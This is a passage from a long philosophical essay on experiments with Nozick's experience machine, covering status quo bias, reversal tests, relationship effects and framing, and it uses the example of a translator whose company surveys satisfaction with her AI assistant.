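The story works because "status quo" has two meanings. It can mean the present level of something, which people preserve by using the therapy when the chemical arrives. It can also mean whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which is a rise in intelligence when the chemical leaves. A person who answers both questions has to consider the same increase under both meanings. In refusing to poison the water, she has already weighed risk and upheaval, so she can't easily cite them later as reasons against the therapy.

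Bostrom and Ord note that people who have lived with the therapy for years may find its full effects less disturbing than people who never had it would, but they think this difference is too small to matter, at least for intelligence. Even so, the double reversal test gives only a strong presumption in favour of the change, which a further argument could still overturn.

### Starting inside the machine

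In *The Reversal Test, Status Quo Bias, and Opposition to Human Cognitive Enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke argued that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord supposed, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof. The experience machine falls outside the test's natural range, because Bostrom and Ord designed the test for quantities that can go up or down by degrees, and a person is either in Nozick's machine or out of it. When there are only two options, the present one can be better without any coincidence.

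Reversing the starting point can still reveal a conflict between a person's preferences. Suppose a woman outside the machine prefers reality, but would have preferred the machine if she had started inside. If the same life is better for her in both cases, one of those preferences is wrong, though we can't tell which from the reversal. The argument fails if the better life depends on where she starts, because both preferences could then be right.

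In Kolber's version, a person already connected to the machine chooses between staying and moving to a real life with much less pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reversed question offers roughly the same trade between pleasure and reality as Nozick's, so people who respond only to that trade should make the same choice in both cases.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, gave 72 undergraduates who had never studied philosophy a reversed version of the experience machine scenario. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that your life so far has been a computer program, and that this was an error. *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the man's explanation from De Brigard's text: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was." You can go back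 to your real life or stay connected, in which case the man's colleagues will remove your memory of the conversation.

De Brigard divided the students into three groups of 24 and told each group something different about the life waiting outside.

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% | 87% |
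| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

People tend to repeat the 13% figure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine, without mentioning that choosing reality meant prison for these students. Nozick's 1989 stipulations rule out this kind of comparison. De Brigard's neutral group, which was told nothing about real life, makes a much fairer comparison. In a survey by Dan Weijers, 84% of students who read Nozick's original text chose reality. The share was 30 percentage points lower in De Brigard's neutral group and 71 points lower in the prison group.

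Thirty points would be a large effect, but the comparison is rough because De Brigard did not test Nozick's text on his own students, and Weijers surveyed students in New Zealand. With only 24 people in a group, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%. The results of the neutral group and the Monaco group differ by one student.

If status quo bias fully explained why people refuse Nozick's machine, reversing the starting point should roughly reverse the answers, and about 84% of the neutral group should have stayed inside. Only 46% did. If the starting point pulls equally hard in both directions, the share who would choose reality without that pull is halfway between the 84% who refused to enter and the 54% who chose to leave, or 69%. This calculation is crude, but it illustrates a point that Rowland (2017) makes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*.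 The machine is the status quo in De Brigard's scenarios, so any status quo bias favours the machine, and the reversed answers are no more neutral than the original ones.

The Monaco group's choices are the hardest to explain without some attachment to the starting point. The millionaire artist's life they were offered was real, and most students would presumably expect to enjoy it more than their own. It should therefore have appealed both to people who value pleasure and to people who value reality, yet half the students turned it down. Those students must have cared about something else, or doubted that they would enjoy Monaco.

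Some of the neutral group may have assumed that real life would be much like the life they knew. De Brigard therefore wrote another neutral version, which said that life outside was not at all like the one they had experienced. This time 59% stayed. He took the results as evidence that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been living, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine.

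### What leaving the machine costs

Basil Smith objected in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011) that De Brigard's students had more to lose than their starting point. Someone who leaves the machine also leaves the people she knows there and has to make new friends in a place she has never seen. In Nozick's scenario, by contrast, other people can plug in too, and the machine can supply any company the user wants. A student who stays in De Brigard's machine for the sake of her friends may be weighing a real loss.

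Smith tested this with his own reversed scenarios, using a more varied sample from two countries. In one, people who went back to reality would have to start afresh, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. In another, someone had recreated their familiar people and surroundings outside, so they would lose nothing by leaving. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) concludes from Smith's results that the prospect of losing relationships may have made De Brigard's students look considerably more biased than they were. Weijers thinks some status quo bias would remain after allowing for this.

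Smith's version without losses is hard to interpret, however. If life outside the machine offers everything the machine does and is also real, even a person who thinks reality matters only slightly has a reason to leave. Philosophers call this the freebie problem, because the person gets the extra good without giving anything up. Many people might choose reality in that scenario and still give it up for a modest increase in pleasure.

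Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, presents a reversed scenario centred on relationships. You are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are in one. You swallow a blue pill and wake up in reality, which is like the life you knew but slightly duller. Most of your friends and family don't exist there or are in machines themselves. Your father is there, but after a few conversations you realise that he isn't the man you know as Dad. A red pill will take you back to the machine and wipe your memory of the trip. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, and argues that status quo bias is the best explanation.

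He also replied to the objection that people go back because they love their families. He wrote that if this is rational, it supports hedonism, because an experienced life can then reasonably matter more to people than a real one. But this reply only helps hedonists if people go back for the pleasure. A man who takes the red pill because he misses his daughter may not be thinking about pleasure. Treating the man's choice as rational also means giving up the claim that he is making a mistake, which the explanation based on status quo bias depends on.

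Weijers later gave the relationship explanation much more weight. In his 2018 slides for *Experience Machine Experiments*, he suggested that most or all of the apparent status quo effect might come from people wanting to keep their relationships. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he went through De Brigard's conditions one by one and concluded that a wish to keep familiar people and places explains the results as well as bias does. That wish also explains Weijers's own earlier results. He had changed his view partly because of a survey in which people became much more willing to enter a machine once their family and friends had entered machines of their own.

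Smith also objected that people filling in a questionnaire don't feel what they would feel if the choice were real, which is a problem for every study of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, since people who are calm and detached are likely to reason better. That reply is fair if researchers want considered judgements about wellbeing, but weaker if they want to predict how the translator will react when the company proposes to switch off her assistant.

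### Four versions and a smaller effect than expected

Weijers (2014) made the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of the starting point. On 15 August 2012, he gave out seven versions of the scenario in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one version and answered anonymously. Four of the versions form a sequence from Nozick's text to one in which nobody has a clear starting point.

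The sequence begins with Nozick's 1974 text. The next version is also about the reader's own life, but she must assume that the machine works perfectly and ignore the effects on other people. These instructions matter because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of people who refused Nozick's machine rejected one of his stipulations, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

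Weijers then asked readers to judge what would be best for a stranger instead of themselves. The stranger, Boris, is offered a permanent place in a machine. In the last version, he discovers that he has been switching between the machine and reality without knowing it and has spent half his life in each. He must now settle in one of them, so neither choice simply continues the life he has had.

| Version | Approved of the machine | Change from the previous version |
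|---|---|---|
| Nozick's text | 13 of 79 (16%) | |
| Cleaner first-person version | 34% | about 18 points |
| Stranger | 43 of 82 (52%) | about 18 points |
| Stranger who has lived half his life inside | 42 of 77 (55%) | about 2 points |

Later accounts differ on some of these figures. Rowland reports that 54.5% of a sample of 82 approved in the half-life version, but no whole number of people out of 82 gives that percentage. Weijers's notes give a sample of 77, and 42 out of 77 is 54.5%. The total increase is sometimes given as 39 points, which comes from subtracting the rounded percentages, but the counts give 38. In his 2018 and 2019 slides, Weijers lists steps of 16, 12 and 12 points, which do not match the 2012 survey.

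The half-life version was meant to remove the advantage of the status quo, but it accounted for only about 2 points of the 38-point rise in approval. If the two versions about a stranger were equally appealing, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 46% of the time. Most of the rise came from removing distractions and from making the decision about someone else's life rather than the participant's own.

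An earlier survey suggests a bigger effect. In 2011, Weijers gave similar versions to philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. Approval was 48% (45 of 93) for the ordinary stranger and 60% (75 of 124) for the half-life stranger, a 12-point difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the 2011 versions, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while in the 2012 versions it only felt as though they did.

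The two surveys are compatible. With about 80 people per version, the 2012 result is consistent with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 18. Combining the surveys, and ignoring the difference in wording, gives an increase from about 50% to 58%. The starting point therefore probably has a modest effect on judgements about a stranger, and the effect could be close to zero.

Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the starting point. In the half-life version, Boris has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine and nearly all his worst ones in reality, which gives readers a reason to recommend the machine that is unrelated to where he starts. But some status quo bias may already have disappeared when the scenario changed from the reader's own life to Boris's, because readers no longer imagine giving up anything of their own. On the 2012 figures, the starting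 point might therefore account for anywhere from almost none of the increase to 20 points of it.

If people refuse the machine because they are attached to their own friends and plans, approval should rise sharply when the question is about a stranger, and change little when the stranger's history changes. The 2012 results fit this pattern fairly well, and the 2011 results fit it less clearly. But people may also be more cautious with their own lives, or more willing to take risks with someone else's, so the rise does not prove that attachment is the reason.

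Weijers concluded that his half-life scenario gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories. Rowland objected that the scenario still makes machine life much more enjoyable. When he made the two lives equally happy, over 90% of people chose reality for Boris. Someone can therefore think reality matters and still recommend the machine when it offers enough extra pleasure.

### How many people would change their answer

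Each of Weijers's students saw a single version, so nobody could be caught contradicting themselves. The group totals nevertheless say something about individuals, provided that the groups were similar. Imagine that every student had answered both Nozick's version and the half-life version. Some would approve of the machine only in the half-life version, and some only in Nozick's. Students who gave the same answer twice would not affect the difference between the totals, so:

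**share approving only in the half-life version − share approving only in Nozick's = 54.5% − 16.5% = 38%**

At least 38% of the students must therefore approve only in the half-life version, so at least 38% must change their answer in one direction or the other. The share who change is exactly 38% if all of them approve only in the half-life version, and it could be as high as 71% if nobody approves of the machine in both versions. These figures describe the students in the survey. Because the groups were small, the lower limit for students like them could be anywhere from about 24% to 52%.

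Readers can change their answer without being inconsistent, because readers of Nozick's text decide whether they would plug in, while readers of the half-life version decide what would be best for Boris. A woman might reasonably refuse the machine for herself because she has a young son, yet recommend it to Boris because reality has treated him badly. The 38% reflects the combined effect of all the differences between the versions. Calling it the rate of status quo bias would be a mistake, especially since the step that deals with the status quo contributes so little.

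Some evidence suggests that people do give conflicting answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Guido Löhr (2018) asked philosophers about several versions of the machine and found their answers inconsistent. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people, so training in these arguments does not seem to help much.

A person who is nearly undecided may also change sides for a small reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people who answer these questions are weighing gains and losses, and that this could explain why their answers vary so much. He points out that Kolber, De Brigard and Weijers all offered only two choices, so nobody could say that they didn't know or that the decision was very close. If many of the 38% were close to indifferent, their changes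 of mind tell us little about how strongly the wording affects people who care a lot about the answer.

### Reasons to keep what exists

Bostrom and Ord recognise that favouring what one has can be harmless. They describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then offered to let them swap. About half the students should have received the gift they would not have picked, yet about 90% kept what they had. Perhaps they had grown fond of their mugs in those few minutes, and Bostrom and Ord accept that this need not be irrational.

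They set this explanation aside because they are interested in ethical judgements about whole societies, where an evaluator should do more than report what she happens to like. Nozick's question, though, is what is good for one person, and what she likes and loves plausibly affects that. The mug may be better for the student who has become attached to it, just as the chocolate is better for the student next to her.

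The political philosopher G. A. Cohen went further in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), arguing that we have reason to keep valuable things that exist now, even if we could replace them with something better. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value would destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, and Cohen thought such a person did not value the painting itself. He said we also value some things because of our own history with them, such as the eraser he had used for most of his career. He saw no reason to preserve injustice.

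Jacob Nebel (2015) used a similar idea in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* to defend the view that a preference for the status quo can be rational. If rationality only requires people to be faithful to what they care about, he argued, then someone who cares about keeping what she has can rationally prefer to keep it. If rationality depends on objective reasons, one of those reasons may be that existing things of value deserve some protection. Two people with the same knowledge could therefore prefer opposite lives without either making a mistake, because each has a different life to protect.

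These arguments support people who refuse Nozick's machine more than people who stay in De Brigard's. Someone outside has actual friends and half-finished work, the sort of things Cohen wanted to protect, while someone inside may have only the experience of a friend. If nobody is behind that experience, someone who stays in the machine out of loyalty is protecting a friendship that doesn't exist, although her memories and feelings are real. A defender of staying could reply that thirty years of shared jokes are worth keeping even if one side of the conversation was a program. The dispute over whether her preference is a bias then depends on whether simulated relationships have value, which reversing the starting point can't settle.

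Conservatism also doesn't justify a preference that follows a mere label. The people who chose investments had no history with the money, and one sentence in a questionnaire gave most of them little reason to be loyal to a company. Bias is the better explanation when people have had no time to become attached to anything. De Brigard's students, by contrast, were imagining losing the life they had actually lived for about twenty years.

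### Why reversal can't pick the better life

If De Brigard's neutral group and Weijers's readers of Nozick are comparable, 84% of people choose reality when they start outside the machine, and 54% choose it when they start inside. These results are compatible with three different views of which life is better. If reality is better for everyone, 16% of the outsiders and 46% of the insiders are wrong. If the machine is better for everyone, 84% of the outsiders and 54% of the insiders are wrong. If the better life is the one a person already has, 16% of the outsiders and 54% of the insiders are wrong.

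The figures do show that some people's answers depend on the starting point, or on something that changed along with it. This matters for the translator's company, which surveys only people who already live with its assistant. In this example, 46% of the people inside the machine approve of it, compared with only 16% of the people outside. A company that surveyed only insiders would find an approval rate almost three times the rate among outsiders.

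The company could run its own reversal by describing the translator's present life to similar freelancers who have never used the assistant and asking whether they would want it, then asking current users whether they would go back. If both groups preferred the assisted life, the company could rule out that each simply favours what it has. If each preferred its own, the company would know that its satisfaction figures depend heavily on whom it asks, but it still wouldn't know who was better off.

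To find out, the company would need evidence about how people's lives go after they change course, like the evidence Steven Levitt collected from people who let a coin toss guide a major decision. It would also need to know what its users think they would lose. If the translator refuses to give up the assistant because she would lose touch with her four new friends, the company could offer to keep them in contact and ask her again.

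## Experiments that change what the machine offers

A person who gives different answers to two versions of the experience machine may be confused, or she may have noticed that the versions offer different things. Several experimenters have deliberately varied how pleasant the machine is, who remains outside, and whether the user loses touch with the world at all. If people's answers change with these features, their approval is some evidence of what they value, even if it is also partly noise.

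A simple model makes the two possibilities easier to tell apart. A person enters the machine if:

**extra pleasure > value of reality + value of the relationships she would lose + incidental influences**

Each term represents how much the thing it names matters to her, measured on a single scale. Incidental influences are things that shouldn't affect her answer, such as a fear of electrodes, and they can push it either way. If people make a stable trade-off, the other terms decide most answers, and the same person weighs them in much the same way each time.

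### A machine no happier than real life

Rach Cosker-Rowland, then publishing as Richard Rowland, removed the machine's extra pleasure from Weijers's half-life scenario. In Weijers's version, a stranger named Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and 55% of readers recommended it to him. In Cosker-Rowland's, half of his best experiences happened in the machine and half outside it, and both of his possible futures would be equally long and happy. The machine would never break. Boris would die unless he picked one of the two lives, so he couldn't carry on as before.

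Rowland gave this version to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 73 said Boris should choose the real life, a split that guessing would almost never produce.

The two results fit together if many people value reality but will trade it for enough pleasure. About 90% chose reality when they gave up nothing for it, and about 45% chose it when they gave up a lot. If the two groups were alike, at least 45% of people would switch between the scenarios because of what they had to give up. The groups may have differed, since Weijers surveyed students in New Zealand. Rowland also changed some other details of the scenario.

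Rowland calls this position pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. On this view, reality is good for us in itself, but pleasure counts for more, so a very pleasant life in the machine can be better than a dull real one. Someone in constant pain could accept the machine without thinking reality is worthless. Rowland reads De Brigard's prison and Monaco results the same way.

Hedonists can object to the equal version because they think the two lives are equally good, and Rowland's form did not offer that answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission is serious enough to undermine the study.

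Rowland had answered this in a footnote. Participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference which life Boris chose. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. Rowland adds that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, yet only eight people ticked the machine. If all eight were indifferent, that would suggest about eight of the 73 were too, which still leaves 65 of the 81 who preferred reality. In fact, seven of the eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

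### The freebie problem

The argument about equal ticking works only for people who are exactly indifferent. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) point out that hardly anyone should be, because a reasonable person is never completely certain of her theory of wellbeing. Even a convinced hedonist should take the real life in case hedonism is wrong, so Rowland's version has the same freebie problem as Smith's version without losses.

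Suppose a woman is 95% confident that only pleasure matters, but thinks that if she is wrong, contact with reality is worth 10 units of pleasure. The expected value of that contact is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. She picks the real life when the pleasure is equal, but takes the machine if it offers more than 0.5 units extra. On Rowland's form, she ticks the same box as someone who would give up years of happiness to stay in the real world. We can't tell them apart by their answers, because the likelihood ratio is about 1.

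Weijers and Nicholls show that the same trick can be used against other theories. Suppose someone who believes that only satisfied desires make a life go well must choose between two lives that satisfy her desires equally, one cheerful throughout and the other gloomy. She should choose the cheerful one, but it would be silly to conclude from this that her theory is false.

Participants could have hedged without working out how confident they were in hedonism, which people doing paid tasks online seem unlikely to have done. Anyone who has shopped knows to take the option that includes something extra. The participants' written explanations are better evidence than the boxes they ticked, because someone hedging would not naturally write that reality matters in itself. But Weijers and Nicholls also warn that people often use reasoning to justify a gut feeling afterwards. And even a sincere statement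 that reality matters doesn't show how much pleasure the person would give up for it.

Their remedy is to give the machine life better experiences than the real one. They describe a man who spent his whole life in a machine with very positive experiences, and another who spent his in reality with slightly positive ones. Readers rate each life from 1 to 10 for how good it was for the person living it. Separate ratings allow a tie without offering indifference as an easy answer, and a tiny doubt about hedonism would probably be too small to change a score. Weijers and Nicholls would count the result against hedonism unless a vast majority rated the machine life higher. A majority as slim as the one in Weijers's half-life scenario would not meet that standard.

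The equal version may have another flaw. The Encyclopedia reports that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think the preference for the real life in such pairs reflects a moral judgement, because someone living in reality can do some good for other people. Rowland told participants to ignore effects on others, but people don't always manage that.

### When friends and family have gone in

In a pair of surveys he presented in 2018, Weijers changed the relationships the machine offers. Participants imagined being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. Each machine serves one person, so they would meet no real people inside, but they would seem to meet improved versions of their favourite people and would have none of the health problems of ordinary life. Weijers asked participants what would be best for them, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of 140 Americans, 42% said they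 should accept.

He gave another 101 people the same story, but added that all their friends, family and dependants had already accepted machines of their own, so there would be no further contact with them either way. This time, 68% said they should accept. Chance is unlikely to explain the 26-point rise, though with groups of this size the true figure could be from about 14 to 38 points.

Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people refusing the machine fell from 58% to 32%. But that share doesn't measure how much each person values reality. If the groups were alike, at least 26% of people would refuse the machine while their friends are outside it and accept once their friends have gone. These people value the machine's pleasures less than reality with their friends but more than reality without them. They might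 value reality without their friends almost as much as the machine or hardly at all, and the percentages would be the same.

Almost a third of participants still refused the machine, even though staying meant living without anyone they love and turning down a happier life. Existing relationships can't explain their refusal, although a belief that they could make new friends might.

Some of the rise may come from following the friends' example rather than from missing them. If everyone you trust has accepted an offer, you have some reason to think it a good one, and you may also want to do what they did. A cleaner comparison would have the friends move somewhere beyond contact, so that you lose their company without learning what they think of the machine.

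Weijers also looked at which kinds of people refuse. In the first survey, people were less likely to refuse if they had felt depressed more often in the previous week or were more interested in virtual reality. Each step up the depression scale multiplied the odds of refusing by 0.58, which would lower a 58% chance of refusing to about 44%. This fits a trade-off, because an unhappy person has more to gain from the machine. Weijers warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these patterns are probably due to chance.

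In both surveys, people who reported more supportive relationships were less likely to stay out of the machine. In the second survey, staying out meant living without their friends, and the greater loss this would be for them could explain the result. It can't explain the first survey, where their friends were still outside. Either the result is due to chance or people with supportive relationships differ in some other way.

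The two surveys matter for the translator's company because her approval depends on what other people have done. Suppose her friends all acquire assistants that fill their evenings, and they stop ringing her. She would sensibly want her own assistant more. The company could then see approval rise as the product spread, even if the product got no better and nobody's values changed. On Weijers's figures, most people would say beforehand that staying out was best for them, but most would say that going in was best once everyone they knew had done so. Both answers could be sensible, and everyone might still have been better off if nobody had entered.

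### A pill, and a machine with no world in it

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) offered participants an "experience pill", which kept the extra pleasure but removed most of the machinery. According to the Encyclopedia, 53% accepted the pill, while 29% accepted a short version of Nozick's machine. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a pill that improves a person's overall functioning.

A pill sounds more familiar than a tank, which may account for some of the increase. But the pill also changes what the user gives up. Someone who takes it still sees her real kitchen and talks to her real sister, and only her feelings change. The Encyclopedia compares it to amphetamines or cocaine, as opposed to drugs such as LSD that alter how the world appears. She may lose the fit between her feelings and her situation. A man who takes the pill before a friend's funeral will know that his friend has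 died and still feel wonderful. Someone can therefore accept the pill and refuse the machine without contradicting himself.

People would give up even less by taking a functioning pill. Someone who thinks more clearly and gets more done may gain pleasure, satisfy more of her desires and achieve more, so hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists could all recommend the pill. Willingness to take it would show only that people don't object to every artificial way of improving their lives.

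If everyone who refused the experience pill would also have refused the machine, then about two thirds of the people who refused the machine (47 of every 71) would also turn down extra pleasure that left reality in place. Some of them may dislike drugs, fear addiction, or want their feelings to suit their circumstances. So refusing Nozick's machine does not necessarily show a preference for reality.

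Inglis (2021) instead took away the simulated world. Her "universal pure pleasure machine" gives every sentient being a constant high like that of heroin. She asked students at a Chinese university whether this would be a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes. Inglis takes this as evidence against hedonism. The Encyclopedia article is more cautious, because some people may have pictured the bliss as boring, which it can't be, and because asking about everyone invites a moral judgement.

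Her question also shows that making a personal choice is very different from judging a future. A person might want an evening of that pleasure and still be appalled by a world that contained nothing else. Even if every user approved of her own evening, that would not mean they approved of the world they were jointly making.

### Are people weighing gains and losses?

On Stevenson's account, people answer by weighing gains and losses, so their answers don't directly express an intuition about what is valuable. He divides wellbeing into how a person is doing, which he links with subjective goods, and how her life is going, which he links with objective goods. Someone in the machine could be doing very well while her life went badly. People's answers then depend on how much of each kind of good the scenario offers, and two people who value the same things may still disagree about whether the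 gains outweigh the losses.

This explains why Rowland and Weijers got such different results from stories about the same stranger. It also predicts that philosophical training won't make people answer every version alike, since people who calculate well should reach different answers when the inputs change.

In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr (2019) tested the idea that philosophers have learned to ignore irrelevant details, so their judgements should count even if other people's are unreliable. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than laypeople, which gives that idea little support.

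Stevenson can reply that some apparent inconsistencies, such as refusing the machine for oneself and recommending it to a stranger, are responses to different losses. That doesn't cover another of Löhr's results, that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did rejected the terms of the scenario or added to them. Philosophers wrote things like "I cannot ignore my husband and son". They were weighing gains and losses, but they included losses they had been told to leave out.

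Philosophers' slight advantage therefore doesn't show whether the answers are calculations or noise, because both accounts predict it. A better test would give the same people the same scenario twice, some weeks apart. Many people will change their answers if the answers are mostly noise, but only those close to indifference will if the answers reflect a stable trade-off.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a much larger sample of philosophers answered whether they would enter the machine. Of 1,642 respondents, 77% accepted or leaned towards no, 13% accepted or leaned towards yes, and 10% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. In *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers, Bourget and Chalmers, explain that they left readers to fill in the details of the machine, and wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational.

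Both points make the 77% hard to interpret. One respondent may have imagined Nozick's breaks every two years, and another may have imagined staying in the machine for life. Someone who thinks the machine would be better for her might still refuse for her husband's sake. The Encyclopedia also suggests that philosophers may have learned the answer along with the example, because philosophy textbooks have long presented refusal as correct. The survey shows what most philosophers say they would do, but it isn't an expert judgment about which life is better.

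People who give the same answer may also differ in how torn they feel. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues that when a thought experiment divides people, many individuals have an intuition in favour of each answer and may use some separate process to choose between them. He calls the existing evidence indirect and inconclusive. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, reports that Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen have since looked for the conflict directly. In one study they asked people whether they felt drawn both ways, and in another they tracked people's mouse movements as they answered. Across fifteen thought experiments, the more participants chose an answer, the more drawn to it the people who rejected it felt.

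Bauer's notice doesn't list the experience machine among the fifteen. If the pattern holds for the machine too, people who refuse Weijers's version, which 42% accepted, will tend to feel more conflict than those who refuse Nozick's original, which 16% accepted. That would fit Stevenson's account, because a closer balance of gains and losses should be harder to judge. It would also mean that the translator could say yes while feeling strongly inclined to say no. Her company could also ask how hard she found the question.

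### What ordinary people count as a good life

People may reveal what they value more clearly when they judge ordinary lives than when they judge a case as strange as the machine. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, compared how much people's use of different words depends on a person's state of mind and on his circumstances. Bronsteen and colleagues describe the experiments based on an earlier draft of the paper. In two of them, participants rated a man who feels cheerful and satisfied, then learned that his family and friends despise him, and rated him again. In two others, Kneer and Haybron combined good or bad feelings with good or bad circumstances.

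Feelings mattered far more than circumstances for every term tested. But circumstances made a substantially bigger difference to judgements about whether the man was "doing well" or had a "good life" than to whether he was "happy". For about two thirds of participants, circumstances had no effect on "happy". So if the translator's company asks a user whether she is happy, most people would consider a yes accurate even if her friends were all pretending. Asking whether her life is going well covers more, but she can only take the pretence into account if she knows about it.

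Bronsteen and colleagues added the satisfaction of desires to the comparison. In their first study, 1,253 people each read one story about Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The researchers varied how happy he felt, how far he got what he wanted, or how much he achieved, and kept the other two high. Participants rated how well his life went for him, from 1 to 7.

| What varied in Richard's life | Low | Middle | High |
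|---|---|---|---|
| How happy he felt | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| How far he got what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |
| How much he achieved | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |

The level of the quality being varied (low, middling or high) explained 29% of the variation in ratings, leaving aside variation due to the other factors. Differences in how strongly each quality mattered explained 11% by the same measure. Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people are pluralists who give happiness the most weight.

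The table shows that most of that weight comes from misery. Making Richard miserable instead of neutral lowered his score by 1.9 points, far more than any other change affected it. Making him very happy instead of neutral raised it by only 0.9, about as much as getting what he wanted (1.0) or succeeding (0.8). Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that happiness may matter most when there is little of it, though they did not design the study to test this.

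That would help explain why people who care so much about happiness still refuse the machine. Nozick asked about replacing an acceptable life with a blissful one, and when life is already acceptable, happiness has no special advantage over other goods. For someone in misery, the machine offers the improvement that people value most. Likewise, if the assistant lifted the translator out of despair, people would probably credit it with a large improvement even if she lost some skill as a result, but they would give it much less credit for making pleasant evenings more pleasant.

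The second study compared happiness directly with the other goods. Each of 1,128 participants read about one person, such as Jenny, who either enjoys teaching ballet in a small town but longs to be famous in Paris, or is famous in Paris but miserable. On the same scale, participants gave happy lives that lacked what the person wanted an average rating of 5.57, and unhappy lives that had it 3.71. They gave happy lives with little achievement an average of 5.02, and unhappy lives with a lot of it 3.89. The type of life explained 25% of the variation in ratings, again leaving other factors aside.

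Bronsteen and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure Jenny's happiness was exactly as strong as her success, so they put more trust in an analysis of how happy and successful each participant thought the person was, and how far they thought the person got what they wanted. In the comparison with achievement, perceived happiness predicted the overall rating with a standardised weight of 0.57, compared with 0.41 for getting what one wants and 0.20 for success. In the comparison with desire, the weights were 0.66 for happiness, 0.09 for getting what one wants and 0.18 for success. Happiness had the largest weight both times, but the weight on getting what one wants changed a great deal, so a developer could not build these numbers into a product as fixed rates for trading one good against another.

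Philosophers seem to disagree with ordinary people here. Bronsteen and colleagues note that 13% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted hedonism and 53% accepted an objective list theory. Philosophers may have different intuitions, or they may share ordinary people's intuitions but reject them after reflection. Some may also have thought that accepting hedonism meant believing only pleasure counts, which most of the people who read about Jenny would also deny.

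### Which changes of answer make sense

Changing one's answer from one offer to another makes sense if the person can point to a difference between the offers that matters to how well the life would go, and would stand by both answers after seeing the offers side by side. Most people who enter the machine only after their friends have gone could do that. So could people who choose reality for Boris when it would not make him less happy, but the machine when reality would make him much less happy. Someone who takes the pill because it leaves her with her real daughter easily meets both conditions, while someone who takes it because swallowing a tablet feels normal probably does not.

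The difference between advising a stranger and choosing for oneself could come from people's attachments in their own lives or from carelessness with other people's lives. A researcher could test this by describing a stranger with a partner, a small son and a half-finished book. If people who refuse the machine for themselves still recommend it to him, their own attachments were not the reason, and they may just be careless.

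People who refuse because the machine might break are harder to classify. They have misread Nozick, who asked them to assume that it works, but their worry would be sensible if a company made them the offer. The translator is right to consider that her assistant might fail, double in price or change owners. An evaluator who discards such answers as mistakes would learn more about the translator's theory of wellbeing but less about whether the actual product is good for her.

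The terms of the offer seem to affect people's answers more than the starting point does. In Weijers's surveys, the half-life version raised approval by only 2 to 12 points over the ordinary stranger version. Removing the extra pleasure, the friends or the machinery moved answers by roughly 45, 26 and 24 points respectively. The comparisons span different samples and wordings, and the larger shifts partly reflect incidental influences, but mostly random answers would not move so far in the expected directions.

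Asking people to stand by both answers has a weakness, because people are good at inventing reasons. A researcher could measure this by adding a difference that can't matter, such as whether the machine is in the east or west wing. If participants cite the wing to defend a change of answer as readily as they cite their friends, their explanations deserve little trust.

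## Experiments on framing, anchoring and labels

People have a reason to change their answer when the machine offers something different. Psychologists and economists have also run experiments that keep the outcome the same and vary only a number, the wording or a label between groups. These experiments better show how much of a person's approval can come from how someone asks for it.

### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

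Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including chocolates, two wines and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. A random device could make either answer binding, so careless answers could cost money. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

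Still, the same students ranked the items consistently. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his coauthors call this combination coherent arbitrariness. People respond sensibly to differences they notice, but the base level of their answers could just as easily have been higher or lower.

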